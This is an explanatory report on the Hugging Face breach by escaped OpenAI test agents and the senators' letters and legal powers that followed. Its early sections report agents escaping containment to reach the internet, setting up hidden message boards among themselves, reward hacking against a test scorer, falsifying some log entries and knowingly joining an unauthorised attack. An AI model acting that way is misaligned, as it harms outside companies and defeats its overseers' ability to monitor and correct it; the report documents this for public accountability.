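# Senators' letters to OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, September 2026

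## The Hugging Face breach and what was known by 9 September 2026

In September 2026 three US senators wrote separately to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, about a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack, some of the models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened a subcommittee investigation. Two Democrats, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, sent requests of their own. Hawley and Blumenthal both wrote on 9 September. By then OpenAI had published a long account of the breach, outside researchers had published a longer one, and reporters had begun to find activity that neither account covered.

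### What OpenAI was testing

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Developers use it to publish their work, download other people's, and store private material, so a break-in can affect far more people than the company's staff. At the time of the letters, the chipmaker Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*.

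The intruders were AI agents, which are models that use software tools to take a series of actions rather than only answer questions. An agent runs a command, looks at the result and picks the next command, and it can continue this way for days. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task. These models also write out their reasoning before they act. People and other programs can read this text, called the chain of thought, and it is the source of most of what is known about why the agents acted as they did.

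OpenAI tests models for hacking ability to measure what they can do and decide which safeguards they need before release, as it explained in its technical report on the breach. In the July test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI's customers get models with filters that block this sort of work. With the filters on, the test would mostly measure the filters, so OpenAI switched them off. It also ran models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks, as OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement on the breach. This is a reasonable way to find the upper limit of a model's ability, but it left containment almost entirely to the test environment, the closed-off computer system OpenAI had built to keep the agents off the internet.

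The two models that took part were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to the public, and a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things.

### From the first note to the attack

The problems began in training, two months before the breach. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published alongside the technical report, gives a timeline that starts on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. The agent left the note in a service that OpenAI ran to supply agents with software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an unauthorised message board through which agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages and files. On 26 May, agents got onto the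 internet from a place where they should have had no access to it. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May.

A month later, on 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the service that carried the message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it failed, and on 5 July OpenAI's security staff took it offline, which wiped the board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled that response did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and Hawley later made that decision central to his letter. On 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

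Accounts differ slightly on when the attack on Hugging Face started. Hugging Face dated it from 9 to 13 July, in a reconstruction that Fortune (2026) covered on 29 July. OpenAI puts the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, between 11 and 13 July. The two companies probably count different events as the start. On 9 July, agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and later used it as a base. On 10 July they obtained working credentials of Hugging Face users, and on 11 July they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's own servers.

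The agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, by OpenAI's count. They ran commands on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They also copied a limited amount of internal data, including private material from other tests of hacking ability, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, though the change never reached a released product.

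The known damage was modest given that level of access. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. It was still checking then whether the intruders had reached partners' or customers' data.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In the notice of 16 July, it said that an autonomous AI system had run the entire attack, that it did not know which model was behind it, and that it had contacted law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

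OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face breach while investigating a separate attack on its own systems. After 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of research servers. An alert that day set off an investigation. On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that both companies were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. A week later it added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the breach.

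Congress was already asking questions by then. On 31 July Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked Altman for a briefing. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), shows they knew that OpenAI's models had escaped, had broken into Hugging Face and had gone unnoticed for some time. They did not mention a message board, which OpenAI did not describe publicly until 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. House Democrats led by Greg Casar also sent 23 questions, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and 42 attorneys general opened a broader investigation, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

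### How many agents, and who counted them

Most of the figures in circulation by September came from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and chains of thought. They had agreed with the company on limits on dates and questions.

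The METR and Redwood review counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for around 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

It is less clear how many agents OpenAI had launched. METR and Redwood wrote of "tens of thousands". The figure that later became common, about 10,000, comes from Chris Painter, METR's president, who gave it to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). That was three weeks after the first letters, so Hawley and Blumenthal could not have had it. The total affects estimates of how readily agents joined in. If there were 10,000 agents, about one in eight found and used the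 board, but if there were several times as many, the share was far smaller. What agents did after joining is better established. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part in it.

Fortune reported that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers, most of which failed. The notice of 16 July had already mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. These actions, captured in Hugging Face's records, don't overlap with the 70,000 messages and files that agents passed among themselves on OpenAI's side.

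### What the agents wanted

OpenAI first said, in July, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood thought the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked. In their account, many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be used. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the breach. The agents had soon worked out how to produce the right flag anyway, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it.

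OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted the flag days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

METR and Redwood found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the other agents. One wrote in its chain of thought that what they were doing was "arguably unauthorized", noted the risk, and carried on. About 7% of the agents whose records the researchers examined had also falsified some entries in those records, in what appeared to be small trials.

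### OpenAI's report of 26 August

OpenAI released its technical report on the same day as the METR and Redwood review. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the review was 91. The dates above come mainly from OpenAI's report, as does much of what the senators later held against the company.

OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour in July to a combination of four habits. The agents cheated on tasks to get a higher score, which researchers call reward hacking, and would not give up on tasks that looked impossible. They also communicated where they had no permission to, and took on goals from one another without much suspicion. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had reinforced attempts to probe beyond the limits of a task, which became more frequent as training went on. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an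 earlier response.

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It had stopped all work with the research model on 25 July, and it now promised stronger isolation for its tests, tighter limits on internet access, and far more automated reading of chains of thought to catch misbehaviour early. According to The Next Web, it also reported that the safeguards on its public products made models more than a hundred times less prone to attack infrastructure. That is reassuring about the products but is little evidence about the next internal test, where the reason for switching safeguards off would still apply. TechSpot reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for the models OpenAI was preparing to release, and said its largest planned training run was still on hold.

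### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September, eight days after the reports, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model a "generational leap" and suggested that people might come to see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. It was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI therefore released it to businesses first, to give them time to fix weaknesses in their systems. But Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quoted the company as saying that paying ChatGPT users would get the model "over the coming days".

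Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes part of the later activity inside its own network, on 19 July, to an unreleased model from the same family as Astra, but stresses that the two models had different final training. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that, when Astra was released, OpenAI's own researchers warned that its chain of thought revealed less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

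### The German wiki and the other websites

On 4 September, the day after the release, Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026), a story about agents that had nothing to do with hacking tests. It reported that the Nightingale collective, a small group of researchers, had searched the open internet in late August for traces of unauthorised agents. The group found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents had used it as a message board to swap answers and tips for cheating on their tasks. About half of the account names pointed to OpenAI, including "OpenAIResearcher".

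The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. An agent first edited it successfully on 24 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A volunteer moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages, but the agents put up backups. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped a day later. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had found the activity and shut it down. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks before the story and kept quiet.

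Reports of more sites followed on 9 September, the day of the first letters. In *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman (2026) cited six sets of investigators who all put the number of further websites above ten, though their totals differed. One counted 18 and the Nightingale group 23. Most of the sites were obscure, such as a chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher, the personal pages of two Polish tech workers and a site about text-editing software. Reuters judged the behaviour to be short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agents went a little further in one case, collecting access keys that people had left exposed online and using them to query an FBI crime-statistics site whose data was already public.

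An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on the breach. In a statement on 5 September, the company said it had handled the breach as a security incident because it had harmed the security of two companies. It said it had treated the wiki activity as misalignment, meaning that an AI system does not follow its developers' intentions, and had regarded misalignment as a matter for research papers. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* called this distinction real. After the reports of 9 September, OpenAI added that its wider review had so far found nothing that matched the breach in severity or scale.

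The outside evidence supports OpenAI on the narrow point that the two incidents were separate. The researchers also believe that two different groups of agents were involved, since those on the wiki had permission to read the web, while those that attacked Hugging Face had to break out first. But the incidents could still have a common cause. Several OpenAI researchers told METR and Redwood that the models behind the breach had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, when the first edits appeared on DseWiki.

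## Three separate letters and the powers behind them

Hawley, Blumenthal and Van Hollen each questioned OpenAI about the breach within about two days, but only Hawley wrote as head of a body that can force a company to answer. In the table below, Hawley's entries come from Reuters and from *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), which describes the records he wants. Blumenthal's come from his letter (Blumenthal, 2026), and Van Hollen's come from an Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

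| Senator | Party | Capacity | Date | Deadline | Questions | Documents or access sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Republican | Chair, Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census | 9 September | 1 October | 16 | Internal communications, technical information, policies, and records on the handling of rogue AI activity |
| Richard Blumenthal | Democrat | Individual senator | 9 September | 24 September | 7, some in parts | Lists of past incidents and of websites the agents used; any safety recommendations that OpenAI rejected or left undone |
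| Chris Van Hollen | Democrat | No committee role reported | Reported 10 September | "Immediately" | None reported | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies to information for assessing OpenAI's models |

### Dates and signatures

Hawley almost certainly sent his letter on Wednesday, 9 September, though press accounts give three different days. Reuters reported that the letter was dated 9 September, and the copy CyberScoop posted has the same date in its file name. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* also said the letters went out that Wednesday. Kapko, writing for CyberScoop, said Hawley sent his on Tuesday the 8th. The Associated Press said he launched the investigation on Thursday the 10th, the day Axios' *Scoop* broke the news.

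Blumenthal's letter is dated 9 September and was the first to become public. MLex's *US Senator Blumenthal questions OpenAI about Hugging Face hack* (2026) carried his statement at 19:00 GMT that day.

The count of three senators comes from combining two news stories. Reuters covered Hawley and Blumenthal, while the Associated Press covered Hawley and Van Hollen. Neither mentioned a fourth letter, though one could have gone out the same week without attracting coverage. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, also worked on AI that week, but through a bill and a private briefing for colleagues. On 4 August, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) announced an earlier letter from Warner and four other Democratic senators to the Trump administration about the government's own review of new models.

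Blumenthal signed with only his name and "United States Senate", without mentioning his committee posts. He sits on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the parent of Hawley's subcommittee, according to the committee's *Committee Membership* page. He also began this Congress as the senior Democrat on its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A February 2025 roster in The Census Project's *Revisions to Census Oversight Committees in the 119th Congress* (2025) lists him on Hawley's subcommittee as well. Law360 could therefore describe the letters as coming from members of one subcommittee. That is correct about the membership but could wrongly suggest a joint inquiry. Van Hollen has no seat on the committee.

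### What "bipartisan" means here

Senators of both parties sent letters, but none signed jointly. Each senator made his own complaint and asked for different things.

Hawley and Blumenthal could plausibly have written a joint letter, since they had already worked together on AI legislation. In 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to submit information to the Department of Energy before deployment. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, the announcement of Blumenthal's letter by his office, describes the bill. Neither senator has publicly explained why they wrote separately.

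Six weeks earlier, on 31 July, Representatives Ogles, a Republican, and Ramirez, a Democrat, had sent OpenAI a joint letter. Both complained that OpenAI's controls had failed and that the company had apparently not noticed in real time. They asked for less than any of the senators did. Their letter set no deadline and had no numbered questions. It only requested a briefing as soon as possible, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

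Republicans had been pressing OpenAI for more than five weeks by the time Hawley wrote. Ogles, a Republican member of Congress, had signed in July. The 15 attorneys general who told OpenAI to preserve evidence in early August were also all Republicans, as Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reported. The Next Web's argument that Hawley's entry made the pressure bipartisan, because it had previously come from Democrats and state law officers, is therefore wrong about Congress and misleading about the states.

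In his letter, Hawley announced an investigation, listed questions and set a date for the answers. Ogles, who also chaired a subcommittee, had asked only for a meeting.

### From a letter to a subpoena

A member letter is a request for information from a legislator acting alone. The recipient may lawfully ignore it, but companies often answer to avoid a public quarrel or because they expect to need the legislator's goodwill later. Blumenthal's letter is a member letter, and Van Hollen's request appears to be one too.

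A subcommittee investigation also usually starts with a letter that the recipient can lawfully ignore, but it differs in what the chair can do next. In 2025 Hawley opened an investigation of Meta over its chatbots' conversations with children, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI*.

To compel an answer, Hawley needs a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. The Senate's standing rules give this power to committees and subcommittees, as the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* explains, and most panels then adopt procedures of their own for using it. The procedure for Hawley's panel is in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rules of Procedure for the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster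 Management* (2025):

1. Hawley notifies the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim of New Jersey, that he wants a subpoena.
2. If Kim approves, or does not object within two days, Hawley can go ahead. Weekends do not count, nor do public holidays when the Senate is out of session.
3. If Kim objects, the subcommittee can still authorise the subpoena by a vote. On the February 2025 roster it had four Republicans and three Democrats.
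4. Hawley then gives written notice to the chair and senior Democrat of the full committee and waits two more days, again without counting weekends. Those two can agree to waive the wait, or Hawley can certify in writing that the matter is urgent.

If nobody objected, the process would take about four working days. The notice to the full committee gives its leaders time to react but no veto. The rule covers witnesses and documents "at a hearing", so Hawley would normally need to schedule one.

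Kim's agreement therefore matters more to Hawley than any other colleague's. A joint letter from Hawley and Blumenthal would have looked stronger to the public but would not have provided the consent the rule requires. If Hawley and Kim had written together, OpenAI would have known that a subpoena could follow within days.

If his own subcommittee blocked his request, Hawley could take it to Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the full committee and can issue a subpoena without any Democrat's consent. Hawley would then depend on Paul's interest in the case. The *Rules of Procedure of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025) require Paul to notify the senior Democrat and normally wait 72 hours, not counting weekends. His power also covers depositions, which are sworn interviews outside a hearing. Most Senate chairs need the senior minority member's consent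 or a committee vote, according to Bloomberg Law (2025), which called it a major expansion of investigatory power when senators removed that requirement for Paul's committee in early 2025.

### Contempt, false statements and obstruction

Three federal criminal statutes determine how much legal risk OpenAI runs with each letter.

Under the contempt statute, 2 U.S.C. 192, a person summoned by either chamber of Congress commits a misdemeanour by deliberately staying away, withholding documents or refusing to answer a relevant question. The punishment is a fine and one to twelve months in jail. The three letters are not summonses, so OpenAI could leave them all unanswered, including Hawley's, without committing contempt.

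Even after a subpoena, contempt proceedings are slow. A subcommittee cannot punish anyone under the contempt statute. It reports the refusal, the full Senate votes on whether to refer the case to a federal prosecutor, and the Justice Department in practice decides whether to bring charges. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a private company to comply, which is often more useful if the goal is to get the documents.

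The false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, applies differently to the letters. It makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully lie to the federal government about something material, or to conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme, with a maximum sentence of normally five years. In Congress, apart from administrative matters such as payments and employment, the statute covers only "any investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee or other congressional body and in line with the chamber's rules.

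Hawley wrote as chair and announced an investigation, so a deliberate lie in OpenAI's answers to him could be a crime, even though OpenAI had no duty to answer. The same lie in a reply to Blumenthal would probably not be a crime under this statute, because he asked on his own authority. This gives OpenAI a reason to check its answers to Hawley more carefully and to say less to him.

The third statute, 18 U.S.C. 1505, punishes anyone who corruptly obstructs an inquiry by either chamber or one of its committees, again with up to five years in prison. Destroying or altering relevant documents can count as obstruction. The statute doesn't mention subcommittees, but a subcommittee acts for its parent committee, so Hawley's investigation is probably covered. From 9 September, OpenAI would therefore have taken a serious risk by deleting records on the subjects he raised, even without a subpoena.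 Blumenthal's and Van Hollen's requests are unlikely to have the same effect by themselves, but they covered much of the same material, so the records OpenAI had to keep for Hawley would include many that the two Democrats wanted.

### Whether a disaster-management panel can investigate a hack

The name of Hawley's subcommittee suggests that it deals with disasters and the census. The Census Project's *U.S. Senate Organizes Census Committees for the 119th Congress* (2025) notes that it was called the Subcommittee on Threats and Spending Oversight until January 2025. That name would have suited an AI inquiry better, but the name has little effect on the subcommittee's legal powers, which depend on what the Senate has authorised.

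That authority comes largely from Senate Resolution 94, which funds the committee. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Full Committee and Subcommittee Jurisdictions for the 119th Congress* reprints the resolution. It lets the committee, "or any duly authorized subcommittee", investigate crime that affects national health, welfare or safety, and lists computer fraud among the examples. It also allows these inquiries to extend to the records and activities of any corporation. The breach fits these terms well because OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials to enter another company's servers. Blumenthal wrote that the operation "could be considered a federal crime".

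A second basis is that the committee handles legislation on most of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the federal government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. Hawley tied the breach to disasters by asking what would happen if AI agents hacked critical infrastructure, banks or utilities, according to Kapko.

The weak point is the phrase "duly authorized". The committee's document lists subjects for the full committee without dividing them among the subcommittees, so it does not settle whether anyone has assigned computer crime to the disaster panel. OpenAI's lawyers could object to a subpoena on this ground, but the objection seems unlikely to help them much, since the full committee plainly has the authority and Paul could issue the same subpoena in its name.

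### What Casar's letter obtained

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had already written to OpenAI on 10 August with 28 other House Democrats, including Ramirez, but without the power to compel a response. Their letter contained 23 questions, many in several parts, and set a deadline of 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They also asked OpenAI to release the breach logs publicly.

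None of the 29 could do much if OpenAI refused. The House, like the Senate, lets its committees issue subpoenas, and many House committees let their chairs do so, often alone, according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). In 2026 all those chairs were Republicans. House Democrats had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange hearings, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Greg Casar also published.

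OpenAI let the deadline pass, published its technical report on 26 August and replied to Casar on 31 August. The reply mostly referred him to material that was already public: OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat conference, its own post, the METR and Redwood review, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. This material answered some of his questions, including his request for a timeline, which OpenAI's publications give in detail.

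In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed nine points that it had left open. He still wanted to know:

- how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing;
- how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone;
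- whether there was any truth in reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests;
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its own policy on dangerous capabilities, and whether the safeguards which that policy required were in place before the test began;
- whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the breach;
- what had become of the credentials and data that the agents took.

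The remaining points concerned the exact instructions and scoring given to the models, whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action, and whether it would commit to guardrails before pursuing AI that improves itself. OpenAI had also not released the logs. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September, but he had no more means of enforcing it than the first one.

In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI mentioned earlier activities during training and testing in May and June, but did not describe or count them. Four days later, Reuters first reported that agents had used the German wiki in those same months. If Reuters' sources were right that officials had known for weeks, OpenAI knew about the wiki when it answered a letter asking how often its models had exceeded their authority. OpenAI could reply that the question covered only models in internal use, not the wiki agents. Members who send a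 letter have no way to contest that reading, while a committee with a subpoena can demand the underlying records and question the people who wrote them.

Casar's group sent a similar letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about breaches involving its own models. Like OpenAI, Anthropic replied with some information, but neither company had been as open as the request demanded, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026).

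### The state attorneys general

The 15 Republican attorneys general were in a stronger position than Casar. Brenna Bird of Iowa led their 3 August letter, and the attorney general of Missouri, Hawley's state, signed it. They told OpenAI to keep its documents, internal communications and data on the breach and earlier incidents. They also asked for records on its safety policies and testing, demanded that it protect employees who report wrongdoing, and called for an immediate stop to tests that push models towards advanced hacking.

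An attorney general can take a company to court. The letter said OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws on consumer protection and data privacy, and warned that a court could penalise the company for losing evidence if a lawsuit followed. That warning matters even before anyone sues, because a company that can foresee a lawsuit generally has a legal duty to keep the relevant records. The demand to stop testing was weaker, because OpenAI could refuse unless a state obtained a court order. The attorneys general did not announce a lawsuit.

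They also asked for a halt to the kind of test that led to the breach, a request none of the three senators is reported to have made. Senators investigate mainly to inform legislation and expose what happened, so they naturally began by asking for information. A state enforcing its consumer laws can ask a judge to stop the conduct.

### OpenAI's public answer

OpenAI answered the senators in the press with a short statement from spokesperson Nate Evans. He told the Associated Press that the breach was an important moment for AI safety and a warning about the risks of more capable AI. He added, "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report on what happened". Kapko received nearly the same statement. Axios got no response, and Reuters got none before it published.

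As in its reply to Casar, OpenAI pointed in the statement to what it had already published. That does not address Hawley's complaint that the published report had important details blacked out. Evans did not promise in the statement to meet the senators' deadlines or hand over documents, and he did not dispute their authority to ask.

On 9 September, the day Hawley and Blumenthal wrote their letter, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, according to The Next Web. The rules would include compulsory written notice when a model gets around security controls.

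### The change of control in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The majority party holds the chairs, so Hawley will lose his subcommittee chair. If he stays on the subcommittee, he will be a minority member, and a new letter from him to OpenAI would carry about as much force as Blumenthal's did in September.

The change could instead give Blumenthal more power. He could become chair of a subcommittee and reissue his seven questions as part of an investigation, backed by a subpoena. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations would be the natural choice because of his seniority there, but Democrats must first decide who gets which post. They may also reorganise the subcommittees, as Republicans did in 2025 when Hawley's subcommittee got its present name.

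The procedures could change too, because committees can rewrite their rules for a new Congress. If the Homeland Security Committee keeps its current rules, the full committee's new Democratic chair will inherit Paul's power to issue subpoenas alone. A Democratic subcommittee chair would still need a vote to issue one, unless a Republican consented or did not respond.

How much of Hawley's own work survives depends on whether he issues subpoenas before January. Resolution 94 contains a clause that kept subpoenas from the previous Congress in force, when Democrats ran the Senate. A subpoena that Hawley issued in 2026 could outlast his time as chair if the next funding resolution has a similar clause. Such a clause would not cover unanswered questions in a letter, so a new chair would have to decide to ask them again.

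Holding someone in contempt would still be difficult with a Democratic majority. Senators can filibuster a contempt resolution, and ending debate takes 60 votes, so Democrats might need Republican votes to pass one. Even if it passed, the Justice Department under President Trump would decide whether to prosecute.

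## Recklessness and liability in Hawley's investigation

Hawley accused OpenAI of being "reckless" because it kept testing after detecting rogue behaviour by its agents. He also asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Whether the accusation is fair depends on what OpenAI's staff knew and when, and OpenAI has published most of the relevant dates. The liability question is harder, because legislators wrote American hacking law with human hackers in mind.

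### What Hawley asked for

Hawley told Altman he was opening the investigation "in light of new, disturbing evidence", Kapko reported. He seems to have meant OpenAI's 26 August report, since Axios said he was responding to the findings of the company's internal investigation.

According to Axios, Hawley's 16 questions are about the breach and the steps OpenAI took afterwards. Neither Axios nor Reuters listed them individually. The records he wants that show why OpenAI's leaders made their decisions would probably be the most informative, because the company has published a great deal about what the agents did but much less about who at the company decided what.

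Hawley also complained that OpenAI "redacted many important details" in its report. Some redaction is normal after a break-in, because a full technical account could help the next attacker or expose the victim's private data. Those are weaker reasons for keeping the details from Hawley, since congressional committees often receive sensitive material in confidence. The redactions would matter far more to the question of recklessness if they removed names, times and decisions from May to July than if they removed only technical steps.

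He also complained that METR and Redwood Research had too little information about what led to the attack and what followed it. Casar (2026) had made a similar point a week earlier, saying that OpenAI let the researchers investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the events of late May, when OpenAI's staff first noticed a problem.

### The decision to resume testing

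Press accounts differ slightly on what Hawley called reckless. According to Reuters, it was that OpenAI continued the tests despite having detected rogue behaviour. According to Axios, it was that OpenAI failed to take more drastic action once researchers knew about that behaviour. The Axios version covers everything OpenAI failed to do from late May onwards. The Reuters version applies most strongly to 7 July, when the tests had stopped and someone had to decide to restart them.

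The argument for recklessness runs as follows:

1. In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and accessing the internet without permission.
2. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July.
3. Anyone who knew this would have seen a serious risk that agents would get out again and harm someone outside OpenAI.
4. OpenAI could have kept the tests switched off until it understood what had happened, at a small cost compared with that risk.
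5. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

OpenAI has confirmed the sighting in May, the alerts and the restart. Casar wrote that OpenAI allowed its evaluations to continue after both alerts. That is fair for June, but it omits that in July OpenAI took the affected service offline and rebuilt it before resuming. The Next Web dates the restart to 8 July. The rebuild counts in OpenAI's favour because it shows that staff did not simply ignore the problem. But they seem to have treated it as a fault in the service, and the agents had a new message board within a day.

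OpenAI replies that nobody understood the implications of the May sighting at the time. It has also said that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board. If so, the argument fails at its third step, at least for those leaders, because they did not know the facts that pointed to the danger.

This is believable for the message board, because an agent leaving a note to ask for a missing file does not look like the start of an attack on another company. It is less convincing for the internet access, because staff could easily see that a barrier had failed.

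OpenAI's reply also implies that one group of employees knew about the problem in May and a different group decided to resume in July. Courts disagree about whether a company "knows" something when its employees each know only part of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew. Other courts have refused to combine employees' knowledge into a guilty state of mind that no single employee had.

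Several kinds of evidence could settle whether OpenAI was reckless:

- **The May reports.** The Next Web asked whether the team that saw the agent told anyone more senior. If a manager responsible for hacking tests had read in May that agents were getting onto the internet, OpenAI's reply would be hard to believe. If the team had recorded it as a minor oddity of training, the reply would be much stronger.
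- **The restart.** Records should show who authorised it, what that person knew about the earlier alerts, and whether anyone objected.
- **Earlier attacks.** OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, in May. That attack became public only after July. If staff knew about it before 7 July, they knew that agents could harm outsiders.
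- **Monitoring.** If the reports of disconnected monitoring that Casar asked about are true, OpenAI's failure to understand what was going on would be partly its own doing.

Almost none of this would appear in the agents' messages and chains of thought, the main material for the METR and Redwood review. It would be in emails, incident tickets and staff members' memories, so Hawley's request for internal communications is a sensible way to look for it.

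### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

Negligence is the least serious of the faults that OpenAI's critics allege. A company is negligent if it fails to take the care that a reasonable company would have taken in the same situation. It does not need to have noticed the danger, provided that a reasonable company would have. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula that American law schools still teach, in which a defendant is negligent if

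B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss if the harm occurs.

For the restart on 7 July, B is the burden of keeping the tests off while OpenAI investigated. OpenAI could apparently bear that burden, since it stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. P is harder to estimate. Agents had already got onto the internet, so another escape was likely, but an attack on another company was less likely. L was potentially very large, because agents with advanced hacking skills and no filters could have attacked a hospital as easily as Hugging Face. This makes a fairly strong case for negligence, whether or not OpenAI's staff understood what they had seen. In their August letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, House Democrats had mentioned only "potential negligence", which is a milder charge than Hawley's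 but easier to prove.

Hugging Face could still find it difficult to win damages for negligence. Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses when the two sides had no contract or other special relationship. Hugging Face's main losses were probably the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, which a court could treat as purely financial.

Recklessness has a narrower meaning in criminal law than in civil law. Under the Model Penal Code, a template many states have followed, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. OpenAI's reply, if true, would be a good defence to that charge, because people cannot consciously disregard a risk they have not recognised.

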